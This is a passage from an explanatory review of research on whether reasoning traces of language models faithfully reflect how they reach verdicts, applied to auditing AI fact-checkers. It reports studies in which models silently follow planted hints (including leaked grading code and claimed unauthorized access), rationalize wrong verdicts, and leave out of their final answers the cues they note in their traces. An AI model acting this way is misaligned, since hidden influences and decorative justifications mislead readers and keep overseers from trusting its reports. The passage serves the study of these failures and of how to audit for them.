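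Most failures came from this kind of unexplained change. The two gpt-oss models often departed from the planted argument as soon as they began writing. The Qwen and DeepSeek models more often stayed consistent until the end, then gave an explanation or answer that contradicted their reasoning. Late contradictions are more troubling for fact-checking, because a model could conclude in its trace that the police figures support the claim, then display a justification that rejects it.

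Faithfulness also varied with the training method. In two model families, MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B, versions trained on written examples scored about 60%. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the scores to 46% and 51%. Accuracy was almost unrelated to faithfulness after adjustment for differences between models and tasks.

The scoring rules limit what we can conclude about a fact-checker from these numbers. A model that adopts the flawed argument and gives a wrong verdict counts as faithful. Under the third condition, a model that points out the flaw and returns to its original verdict counts as unfaithful, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Such cases can't account for most of the failures, since unexplained changes of course were more common, but the score is still a poor training target for a fact-checker.

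The planted arguments were also in o3's style, and a model may abandon text that doesn't resemble its own. Commercial services mostly don't accept edited reasoning traces. When Han and colleagues put the argument into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as the user's opinion.

### Eleven commercial models

Another 2026 protocol does not require editing hidden traces. In *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, Saffarini gave 30 problems to four Claude models and seven GPT models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Saffarini then corrupted each model's own chain of thought in four ways, for a total of 1,320 trials: an arithmetic error, a reversed piece of logic, a swapped fact and a deleted step.

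In each trial, the model had to give two answers, one following the corrupted reasoning and one worked out from scratch. By this measure, 56.1% of trials were faithful. The newest models scored 67–69%, older ones 50–59% and the smallest 35–42%. In a companion paper, *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini calls reasoning decorative if a targeted error leaves the model's answer unchanged even though the model can repeat the corrupted reasoning on request. The reasoning was decorative in about a fifth of trials.

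The improvement with newer models does not necessarily conflict with Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models relied less on their reasoning, because the two tests measure different things. Following corrupted reasoning on request partly depends on carrying out instructions, which newer and larger models do better. A high score therefore shows that a model can follow the text when asked, but is weaker evidence that it does so in ordinary use.

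Saffarini also asked the models whether a corrupted chain contained an error. They detected an error in 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without, which is surprisingly low for models that can easily check a division. When the chains followed a "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3" template, the detection rate rose above 95%, because the models could find the error by matching text. The rate depends so much on layout that it is a poor guide to whether a fact-checker would notice a wrong ratio. The protocol was also not designed for claim verification, and the models tested are no longer the newest.

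### The line that states the verdict

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) argues that many corruption tests mostly detect where the answer appears in the text. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5 3B school mathematics problems with worked solutions that ended in a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. When the answer line was deleted first, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

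In one experiment, a researcher kept the correct working but added a wrong answer line. Models with about seven billion parameters almost always gave the wrong answer. Larger models did so less often. A 14-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line on 30% of problems, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so on about 1%. Large commercial fact-checkers are probably much less prone to this than the small models that researchers usually test.

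In the crime trace, step 4 states the verdict. An auditor who corrupts it to "The evidence supports the claim" and sees the verdict change has learned that the checker copies its last line, which says nothing about whether the division mattered. Garcia recommends three controls, which would work as follows here:

1. Ask for the verdict with the claim and the evidence but no trace.
2. Note where the trace states the verdict, and delete that line before corrupting anything else.
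3. Corrupt every step in turn, not only the one that seems important.

A baseline without a reasoning trace is especially important in fact-checking because the evidence is already in the prompt. If the checker gets as many verdicts right without a trace as with one, it may resist a planted error only because it can reach the verdict directly from the evidence. In Aarnes and Setty's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash was usually slightly more accurate without reasoning, so a corruption test on those claims would have been little use for studying its traces.

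Corruption tests, like truncation tests, can also measure confidence instead of counting changed verdicts. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the lead that a model gives the correct answer over the best wrong one, scaled so that they could compare different models:

loss of confidence = (lead with clean reasoning − lead with corrupted reasoning) / |lead with clean reasoning| × 100

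If the lead falls from 2.0 to 0.5, the loss is 75. If it instead rises to 3.0, the loss is −50, meaning the model became more confident once its reasoning contained an error.

Ye and colleagues found both patterns on true-or-false logic questions, which resemble claim verification in form. The average loss of confidence was 84.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and 20.6 for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. For Gemma 2 9B it was −52.5, meaning that confidence rose, although Gemma answered 99% of the questions correctly. Gemma was evidently not getting its answers from the written steps. The figures combine the effects of corrupting a step and removing everything after it, but missing steps could hardly have made Gemma more confident if it had needed them.

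### A model that writes every position at once

Only one study combines forced verdicts, delayed verdicts and corrupted justifications on real claims, and it uses an unusual kind of model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so a verdict at the end can depend on the reasoning before it, but a verdict at the start can't depend on reasoning that doesn't exist yet. A masked diffusion language model fills in blanks instead:

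1. It starts with the claim, the evidence and a row of blank positions for its answer.
2. It predicts a word for every blank at once, taking the whole row into account.
3. It fixes the prediction in which it is most confident and leaves the other positions blank.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until no blanks remain.

The model can therefore decide the verdict first even when it appears last in the text. An experimenter can also leave the verdict blank for as long as they like, or fill it in and let the model write a justification around it.

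Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, used these options to test LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters, on the 500 claims in the AVeriTeC development set. The prompt gave the evidence as questions and answers, and the model had to choose between "supported" and "refuted" and write a justification of about 48 tokens. Two ordinary models of the same size served as comparisons, including Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for each layout.

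| Model | Verdict first | Justification first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 69.7 | 72.5 |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5 | 88.0 |

Whether the verdict or the justification came first made little difference to any of the models. Qwen3-8B probably reasons its way to a verdict before it writes either part, so the order has little effect. LLaDA fixed the verdict within its first few steps under both layouts, long before it had finished the justification. On the crime claim, it settled on "refuted" while most of the sentence about the police figures was still blank.

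Devasier then kept the verdict blank until the model had filled in a given share of the output.

| Share of the output written before the verdict | Correct verdicts (%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2 |
| 25% | 86.6 |
| 50% | 79.2 |
| 75% | 73.8 |
| 90% | 71.9 |

The first quarter of the reasoning had no effect on accuracy because it is mostly formatting. After that, accuracy fell steadily. The model often leaned towards the right verdict early on, then switched to the wrong one as errors built up in its justification. Devasier calls this refinement drift.

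In another experiment, Devasier gave the model the wrong verdict and had it write a justification. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the assigned verdict and supported the correct one. In the other 56%, the model rationalized the wrong verdict. Of all justifications, 37% contained faulty logic, 13% invented facts, and 6% failed in other ways. Another language model sorted the justifications, so the breakdown is approximate. Even so, a reader can't assume that a model will be unable to justify a wrong verdict.

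Finally, Devasier gave the model those corrupted justifications and left only the verdict blank, after hiding words such as "true" and "refuted" that would have revealed it. Accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% with justifications written by human annotators. One claim was that the Senate confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the US Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence included her confirmation but not its date. The corrupted justification contained a made-up date in September, and the model wrongly rejected the claim.

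The gap between 57.3% and 97.1% shows that the verdict depends strongly on the text, but a bias towards "refuted" accounts for part of the result. With corrupted justifications, the model got 73.4% of refuted claims right and only 17.2% of supported ones. These figures average to 57.3% only if about 71% of the claims were refuted, so a checker that always answered "refuted" would score about 71%. That is well above 57.3% and almost the same as the 71.9% that LLaDA reached with the longest delay. Devasier attributes the imbalance partly to the hidden words, because a justification that calls a claim a hoax is still clear without them, while one that supports a claim loses most of its signal.

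### Settled early, but still open to influence

The model settles its verdict before writing most of the justification, yet its verdict changes when the justification changes. These results are compatible because the first describes a normal run and the second describes an altered one.

In a normal run, LLaDA fixes the verdict before it writes the justification, so the justification can't have caused the verdict. The experiment with corrupted justifications reverses this order. It supplies the text while the verdict is still blank, and the model then uses it. A model can therefore be very sensitive to a justification that played no part in its usual verdict. Similarly, someone who decides at a glance that the crime claim is false might change their mind after reading a bad calculation, but that wouldn't show that a calculation led to their first decision.

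This sensitivity matters most when the verdict comes after the reasoning, because an ordinary model then bases its verdict on the whole trace. Even if "refuted" was the more likely verdict at the start, the model may change it after wrongly writing that 618 divided by 412 is 2.0. This could explain why reasoning sometimes makes a checker worse, but Devasier's results don't show that it happens in ordinary models, where writing the justification first did no clear harm.

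The study has other limits. LLaDA-8B is a single small model, and unlike the fact-checkers most people use, it doesn't write from left to right. Devasier ran each test once. LLaDA's procedure gives the same output every time, but the other two models' scores could shift by a few points on a rerun. The prompt contained evidence that people had already gathered, the justifications were very short, and the model couldn't answer that the evidence was insufficient. The 14-point drop under delay is too large to be noise, but it may be specific to this kind of model.

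### Can the tests tell a true explanation from a false one?

All these tests rest on the assumption that how a verdict changes when the text is edited shows whether the original text was faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) checked this assumption in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by creating explanations whose faithfulness they knew in advance.

One of their four tasks is a simple form of fact-checking, with questions such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" They made two versions of a model, one given the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no, but for different reasons, so the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. They mostly changed the model's beliefs by stating the new fact in the prompt.

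A good test of faithfulness should give the true explanation a higher score than the false one. Zaman and Srivastava measured how often each test did so:

diagnosticity = pairs in which the true explanation scores higher / all pairs

Guessing would give 50%. The first two results columns use how much the model's confidence changed. The last column uses only whether the answer changed, which is how Lanham and colleagues first scored the tests.

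| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B, changed answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 75.2 | 41.6 | 3.0 |
| Filler | 82.4 | 28.0 | 0.8 |
| Planted mistake | 49.3 | 40.5 | 7.4 |
| Paraphrasing | 56.1 | 56.3 | 27.8 |
| CC-SHAP | 55.9 | 59.8 | not applicable |

CC-SHAP compares the words in the prompt that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. It was the best test for Gemma, but only a little better than chance. The filler test was the best for Qwen, but it ranked the false explanation higher in almost three quarters of Gemma's pairs. The planted-mistakes test did no better than chance for either model. Across all four tasks, the paraphrasing test beat chance most often, in five of eight measurements, and no test beat chance for every task and model.

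The very low scores in the last column reflect ties, which the formula counts as failures, and not higher scores for false explanations. A test that records only "changed" or "unchanged" will usually give both explanations the same score. Most published corruption results, including the areas that Lanham and colleagues calculated, are based on counts of these two outcomes.

A trace that stops mid-sentence or consists only of dots is unlike a model's usual input, so the model's confidence may drop partly for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. That could explain why the filler test gave opposite results for the two models.

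The evaluation has weaknesses. It used single-sentence explanations, most of which the researchers generated themselves, and its main experiments used models with only seven to nine billion parameters. Larger Qwen models gave no consistent improvement. The new fact was usually in the prompt, so the false explanation also contradicted the prompt. A test could therefore have scored well by detecting ungrounded statements, but most tests still did badly.

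An auditor could adapt the method to the crime claim. One prompt would give 412 offences for 2019 and 618 for 2023, and the other would reverse them. Both sets of figures refute the claim that crime doubled, but "offences rose by only half" is a true explanation only for the first. If a corruption test can't rank the true explanation above the false one over a few hundred such pairs, its score for any single fact-check is of little use. Its average over many claims may still show roughly how much the text affects the verdicts, as in the comparison between algebra and school science.

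### When the model repairs the error

When a model openly corrects an error inserted into its reasoning, a simple corruption test counts the correction as a sign of unfaithfulness, although people would want a fact-checker to correct such errors.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, separated such cases by hand. They planted number errors in correct solutions to school mathematics problems, making sure that each error would lead to a wrong answer if carried through, and had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B continue from the error. They called a recovery faithful if the model explicitly identified the error, and unfaithful if it reached the right answer without mentioning one.

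All three models recovered more often from large errors than from small ones. When the error grew from 1 to 101, GPT-4 made more open repairs and fewer silent ones, while Claude and Llama mostly made more silent repairs. Counting only unchanged answers would have hidden this difference. Yee and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery. They could not build an automatic method that labelled the recoveries accurately, so an auditor who wants to tell them apart will probably have to read the traces.

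GPT-4 was most likely to recover when the planted error changed a number that had already appeared correctly, and least likely when the error occurred twice. In fact-checking, many numbers have already appeared correctly in the evidence. If an auditor changes "618" to "824" in step 1 of the crime trace, a careful model will often go back to the evidence and use the right figure. A plain corruption test would then give a more careful checker a worse score.

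A trace that openly corrects the ratio isn't unfaithful, because its verdict follows from the corrected figure. If anything, the correction is evidence that the original trace was faithful, since the model returned to the same calculation. It isn't proof, because a model that had already reached "refuted" for another reason could also write a correction to make the text fit.

After a silent repair, the edited trace is unfaithful because its verdict contradicts the written ratio of 2.0. Something the model didn't write down determined the verdict. But this doesn't make the original trace unfaithful. As with an early verdict, the model may have done the comparison internally, and planting an error can't show whether it did.

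Suppose an auditor plants a decisive error in 100 traces. The verdict follows the error in 50, and the model repairs the error openly in 30 and silently in 20. Under a plain corruption test, half the traces would count as unfaithful, although the model's verdict contradicts its text in only 20. For those 20, as for early verdicts, changing the 2023 figure to 830 would show whether the checker uses the figures.

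When Yee and colleagues told the models to be careful to notice and fix any mistakes, open repairs increased in all three, and silent ones generally decreased. The instruction would be easy to add to a fact-checking prompt, but nobody appears to have tested it there.

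## Whether the traces of reasoning models are more faithful

Many of the experiments so far used ordinary models, but a fact-checker would probably use a current commercial reasoning model. On the basic cue test, reasoning models name the cue that changed their answer more often than ordinary models do. The size of the difference is unclear, because published rates for DeepSeek-R1 alone run from 39% to 95%. None of the cue tests below used claim verification.

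### Reasoning models against ordinary ones

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compares three reasoning models with ordinary ones, including DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1. Chua and Evans ran the cue test with seven cues on questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Another model judged whether the reasoning described the cue's effect on the answer, and repeating the text of the cue did not count.

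The table shows how often the models described the cue, as a percentage of the switched answers, for five of the seven cues.

| Cue | QwQ 32B Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside an option | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for an option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
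| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

DeepSeek-V3 described the professor's influence 7% of the time, compared with 59% for R1. The advantage of reasoning models is large for cues in the prompt but disappears when a user objects to an answer. In a fact-checker with a chat window, a user could easily dispute a verdict of "refuted". If the model then reverses itself, the new trace will probably give new reasons without mentioning the objection.

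Chua and Evans suggest that the difference comes from training. Developers train ordinary models partly with reward models, which score a whole response, including its reasoning, on how much people would like it. A response that admits to following the professor looks worse than a confident argument for the professor's answer. R1's training mostly scored only the final answer, so it did not penalize such admissions. Chua and Evans had no access to the companies' reward models, so they used GPT-4o to score pairs of responses. It strongly preferred responses that hid the cue. This is only indirect evidence for their explanation, since the real reward models may behave differently.

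### Six hints and a correction for chance

A study from Anthropic gave a less encouraging picture. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues used questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and inserted six kinds of hint:

- the user's opinion
- an earlier turn in which the model seems to have given the hinted answer
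- a visual mark beside the hinted option
- metadata that contains an answer
- grading code that reveals the expected answer
- a note that the model has gained unauthorized access to the answer

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a later study that reused the six types of hint, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than traces that named it, so a longer trace is not a sign that the model has disclosed the hint.

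These rates include a correction for chance, which Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, restate as follows:

score = min(mention rate / α, 1)

The mention rate covers only answers that moved to the hinted option, and α is the estimated share of those moves that the hint caused. Some answers land on the hinted option by chance, and their traces have no influence to report. The correction estimates how many by looking at moves to options that the hint did not favour, on the assumption that chance moves spread evenly:

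α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

Here *p* is the share of questions on which the answer moved to the hinted option, *q* is the share on which it moved to any other option, and *n* is the number of options. The formula subtracts 2 because neither the original answer nor the hinted one counts as another option.

Suppose a fact-checker judges 200 claims using four possible verdicts. A hint changes 40 verdicts to the hinted one and 10 others to one of the remaining two. Then α = 1 − .05 / (2 × .20) = .875. If 14 of the traces for those 40 verdicts mention the hint, the raw rate is 35%, and dividing by α raises it to 40%.

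The formula is undefined when there are only two labels, such as "supported" and "refuted". A verdict has no third label to move to, so *q* and *n* − 2 are both 0, which gives 0 divided by 0. This problem affects any checker that answers only yes or no and some exam-style questions, including an example that Luo and colleagues print from their own test set.

An auditor can get the missing estimate of chance changes by rerunning the unchanged prompt. In the audit of 200 claims described earlier, allowing for the verdicts that changed on a plain rerun raised the mention rate from 11% to 15%. With three or four labels, too, a rerun is probably safer than assuming that chance changes spread evenly, because Su and colleagues found that most changed verdicts moved to or from "not enough information". *CRoS* (2026) instead uses open-ended questions on which a model is unlikely to guess the hinted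 answer, but a fact-checker that must choose from a fixed list of verdicts can't do the same.

### Twelve open models, then thirty

Young tested the six types of hint on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 MMLU and GPQA questions and always hinting at a wrong option. The five types that consist of added text changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 69.7% of the corresponding traces relied on the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

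How often models credited a hint depended heavily on its type. They credited the note about unauthorized access 79.4% of the time, the expected answer from the grading system 77.7%, a professor's belief 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. The two lowest rates are the most relevant to fact-checking, since a professor's belief resembles an expert's or official's view of a claim, and an earlier answer resembles a previous verdict on it.

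DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain some of the difference. The model may also have been updated, and the judge may have used a looser standard.

Researchers who reran the six original hints on thirty models in 2026 couldn't reproduce the R1 figures either. R1 followed wrong hints much less often than Chen and colleagues had reported and acknowledged them much more often. When the researchers replaced their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, with the older Claude 3 Opus, R1's acknowledgment rate was close to the original 39%. The choice of judge therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement about how often R1 acknowledged the hints, but not about how often it followed them.

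The rerun also found that all thirty models still followed some wrong hints. Anthropic had suggested otherwise in its documentation for some Claude models, writing that the test no longer worked because the models had largely stopped using the hints. Newer Claude models did follow wrong hints less often than the ones Chen and colleagues tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly responded to a user's wrong opinion but often followed the leaked grading code. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more than most and rarely mentioned them.

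All thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was right. The median gap was 34 percentage points. It fell to 19 points after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help, since the model might have answered those correctly without using the hint. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) found a much wider gap on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases and helpful hints in less than 2%. It also rechecked its answers less when the hint was helpful, so the hint was affecting its reasoning even when R1 didn't mention it.

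A likely reason is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has to write something to get past the conflict, whereas a right hint creates no conflict. Richards and colleagues also saw small models leave the hint unmentioned when it was the correct answer presented as a user's guess. An auditor who plants only misleading cues will therefore overestimate how often a checker discloses cues in general.

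In the thirty-model comparison, outside researchers can see only summaries of the reasoning from the GPT and Gemini models and from Claude models starting with Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6's raw traces may include mentions of the hint that the summaries omit, so its low mention rate can't be compared directly with R1's.

### Three counts of the same traces

The same traces can get different faithfulness scores depending on the judge. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the 10,276 traces from the 12 open models in three ways. A search for telltale phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave an overall faithfulness rate of 74.4%. Sending the traces without a match to a panel of three language models raised the rate to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, the rate was 69.7%.

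| Hint | Phrase search (%) | Search plus panel (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's belief | 96.8 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| Model's earlier answer | 67.9 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Metadata | 59.8 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| Unauthorized access | 87.7 | 88.4 | 79.4 |
| Grading system | 79.8 | 80.6 | 77.7 |

The methods disagree most about the professor. Of the 2,034 traces with that hint, the search plus panel and Claude gave the same label to 1,149, or 56.5%. That is barely better than chance. The search plus panel called 97.3% of the traces faithful and Claude called 53.9% faithful, so two unrelated judges with those habits would agree 53.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

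κ = (.565 − .537) / (1 − .537) = .06

In 883 traces, the phrase search plus panel counted an acknowledgment that Claude rejected, and the reverse happened in only 2. A trace might note that the professor favours C and then argue for C entirely on its merits. The phrase search counts that as an acknowledgment, but a stricter judge doesn't, because the trace never presents the hint as a reason for the answer.

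The choice of method also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the search plus panel and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth and third. Young did not compare any of the methods with human labels, so the figures show how far the methods diverge but not which is right. Zaman and Srivastava compared their own judge with human labels and found that it missed most of the mentions.

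A fact-checking audit needs the strict standard, because a phrase search would score almost any trace about a senator's claim as disclosure.

### Named in the trace, missing from the answer

All these rates concern the reasoning, but most readers of a fact-check see only the final answer. Young searched the trace and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". Across the 12 models, about 87.5% of traces contained such words, compared with about 28.6% of answers. The table shows eight of the models.

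| Model | Trace contains hint words (%) | Answer contains hint words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 89.6 | 1.3 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 93.8 | 9.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3 | 79.9 |

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, sorted 10,506 answers that followed a hint according to where the hint words appeared. These words were in both the trace and the answer in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. When they appeared in the trace, they were missing from the answer almost two-thirds of the time.

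Where models mentioned a hint depended on the type of hint. Their answers repeated the professor's belief in 58.8% of cases, perhaps because citing an expert looks respectable. The hint words appeared only in the trace in 72.2% of cases where the hint was a supposed earlier answer, and in 62.7% of cases where it involved unauthorized access.

Keyword matching probably exaggerates the gap, because the lists include ordinary words such as "source", "evaluation", "consistent" and "pattern". A trace of several thousand words may well contain one of them for unrelated reasons, while a short answer probably won't. But this can't explain the result for a model like GPT-OSS-120B, which used a hint word in none of its 819 answers.

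This gap matters more than the differences between traces for a fact-checker that publishes only its displayed justification. Suppose a senator's name changes 100 verdicts and the checker behaves like the average of these models. About 88 traces would refer to the senator, but only about 33 justifications would. Readers of the other justifications would see a normal explanation based on the police figures. Arcuschin and colleagues found something similar when Claude 3.7 Sonnet expressed doubts about film dates in its trace but never in its answer.

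The comparison isn't exact, because a multiple-choice answer can be very brief, whereas a justification has to give reasons and so has more room to mention the cue. But it also has more room for plausible reasons that had no effect on the verdict, and nobody appears to have measured which tendency is stronger in fact-checking.

### Where the cue arrives, and how hard the model thinks

A fact-checker gets much of its information from a search tool rather than the user. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that affects what a model discloses in its trace. The researchers gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of the user's leanings. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in a tool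 result. They were either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

Gema and colleagues counted a trace as disclosing the cue only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is stricter than a mention. They then combined this rate with how often the answers followed the cue:

unverbalized adoption rate = cue-following rate × (1 − mention rate)

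The result is the share of all cued answers that follow the cue without admitting it. Using it avoids misleading comparisons between checkers. If one checker follows a cue on 10% of claims and mentions it in 20% of those cases, its rate is .10 × .80, or 8%. A checker that follows the cue on 40% of claims and mentions it in 80% of those cases has a rate of .40 × .20, also 8%. The second checker looks much more honest because it admits following the cue more often, but both give readers the same share of silently influenced verdicts. In the audit with the senator, the rate is .18 × (1 − .11), or 16%, which is 32 verdicts out of 200.

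The rate of unverbalized adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher in all 15 models when the cue came from a tool, although the wording was identical. Raw material also led to more unverbalized adoption than summaries in 28 of 30 comparisons. The size of these effects may not carry over to verdicts, because the questions concerned values rather than facts and tailoring an answer is sometimes reasonable. The higher rate with tools is still a concern, because a fact-checker usually gets a publisher's name or reliability rating through a search.

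When Gema and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's effort setting from medium to high, its silent adoption fell by 5 to 12 points. The model followed the cue about as often as before but admitted it more often. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling, another large open model, showed no consistent improvement. Even for GPT-OSS, the gain may partly reflect longer traces, which give a judge more text in which to find an admission.

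Instructions were also unreliable. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute all relevant information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tool and user cues in seven models, but in four of those, mainly because the models silently adopted user cues more often.

Luo and colleagues told two small models to ignore any opinion the user had expressed. The models' corrected mention rates fell from 22.5% to 1.9% in one and from 12% to 0% in the other. The instruction may also have made the models follow the opinions less often, which would be an improvement, but the mention rate doesn't show whether it did.

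Luo and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require the model's explanation to be faithful. A second model lists the details in the prompt and deletes those that the explanation doesn't credit. The original model then answers again from the shortened prompt. If a trace about the crime claim never cites the senator as a reason, the checker would remove the senator and judge the claim again. The method works with commercial models and could suit fact-checking well, although the team tested it on hinted questions and questions about social bias.

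### Rewarding only the answer

Chua and Evans credit outcome-based training with making reasoning models more candid. Other evidence suggests that such training gives a model little reason to use its reasoning, or to make it clear. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models on 40 tasks with rewards for correct answers alone. Before and after training, they measured two properties of the reasoning:

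- Causal importance. They ran a truncation test with a cut after every token, comparing the probability of the final answer at each cut with its probability after the full text. A score near zero means that the reasoning made almost no difference.
- Sufficiency. They deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. If that model gave the same answer both times, the reasoning was clear enough to stand alone.

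For the main model, Qwen2.5-3B, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On some of the others, the model's reasoning shrank to a vague plan while its answers got better. Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On the tasks where its reasoning had scored low in the end, this training worked about as well, which suggests that the model had never needed to reason in writing on them.

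Claim verification may often be that sort of task. Rao and Callison-Burch found that most claims in a leading benchmark need only a matching passage. A small verifier rewarded for correct verdicts on such claims could become much more accurate while its rationale stopped influencing its verdicts. When Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, rewarding correct verdicts made the model rely more on source ratings, which suggests a related danger.

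Both problems seem fixable. A small amount of training on good written examples beforehand raised both of Yu and colleagues' scores, and so did adding the scores to the reward, without loss of accuracy. Han and colleagues also found that two model families were less faithful after reinforcement learning than after training on examples. But Yu and colleagues' models had at most seven billion parameters and learned one narrow task at a time, so their results are weak evidence about how a large commercial model's reasoning develops.

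### Reasoning models as judges

A fact-checker's readers would benefit most if reasoning stopped cues from changing the verdict. Studies of LLM judges have produced conflicting results on whether it does.

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with related non-reasoning models by attaching false endorsements to wrong answers. They concluded that reasoning models are more robust on factual questions. The table shows the percentage of judgments that stayed the same after an authority endorsed a wrong answer.

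| Subject | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-70B, made from Llama 3.3 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 51 | 92 | 46 | 34 |
| Chemistry | 30 | 79 | 27 | 42 |
| History | 62 | 70 | 69 | 32 |
| Psychology | 76 | 78 | 79 | 48 |

The conclusion holds for the DeepSeek pair, especially in mathematics and chemistry, but fails for the Llama pair in three subjects out of four. R1-70B may be erratic, since its accuracy on mathematics questions with no endorsement ranged from 37% to 57% across the study's experiments. A model whose answers vary that much will look easily swayed even if the endorsement has no effect. Reasoning gave much less protection on matters of preference. When Wang and colleagues told R1 that a majority favoured the worse response, its accuracy on one dataset fell from 73% to 37%.

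Wang and colleagues also found that the DeepSeek models were particularly susceptible to the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it". Placing it between two responses made the models favour the later one. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to treat text after such phrases as a considered conclusion.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, made a cleaner comparison by testing the same model, Qwen3 4B, with its thinking mode on and off. With thinking on, about 91% of its judgments stayed the same after a biasing change to the prompt, compared with about 85% with thinking off.

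Most of that gain looks like a general increase in consistency. One of the changes, an irrelevant sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter, altered 10.8% of judgments without thinking and 6.2% with it. A false claim that 90% of people preferred one response altered 13.5% and 8.2%. The false claim therefore altered only 2.6 points more judgments than the irrelevant sentence without thinking, and 2.0 points more with it. Thinking made the judgments more stable overall, which is useful, but hardly changed the judge's resistance to false majority claims in particular.

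Neither study counted how often the judges named the cue, and both used models that are now old. Together they suggest that reasoning protects a verdict much more when the model can work out the answer itself than when it can't.

### What to expect when a reasoning model checks claims

*Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026) used five reasoning models to generate tens of thousands of traces for real claims from LIAR and PolitiFact, to score how well the models reasoned. But nobody appears to have changed the speaker, date or source in such prompts and counted how often a reasoning model's traces mention that the change influenced the verdict, so predictions about fact-checking have to come from the other tasks.

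A strong reasoning model should usually label the crime claim "refuted" whoever made it. Dividing 618 by 412 is more like the mathematics questions, where false authority mostly did not change R1's answers, than the history questions, where it often did. Whether a policy "failed" is more a matter of judgment, so a senator's name could affect that verdict more.

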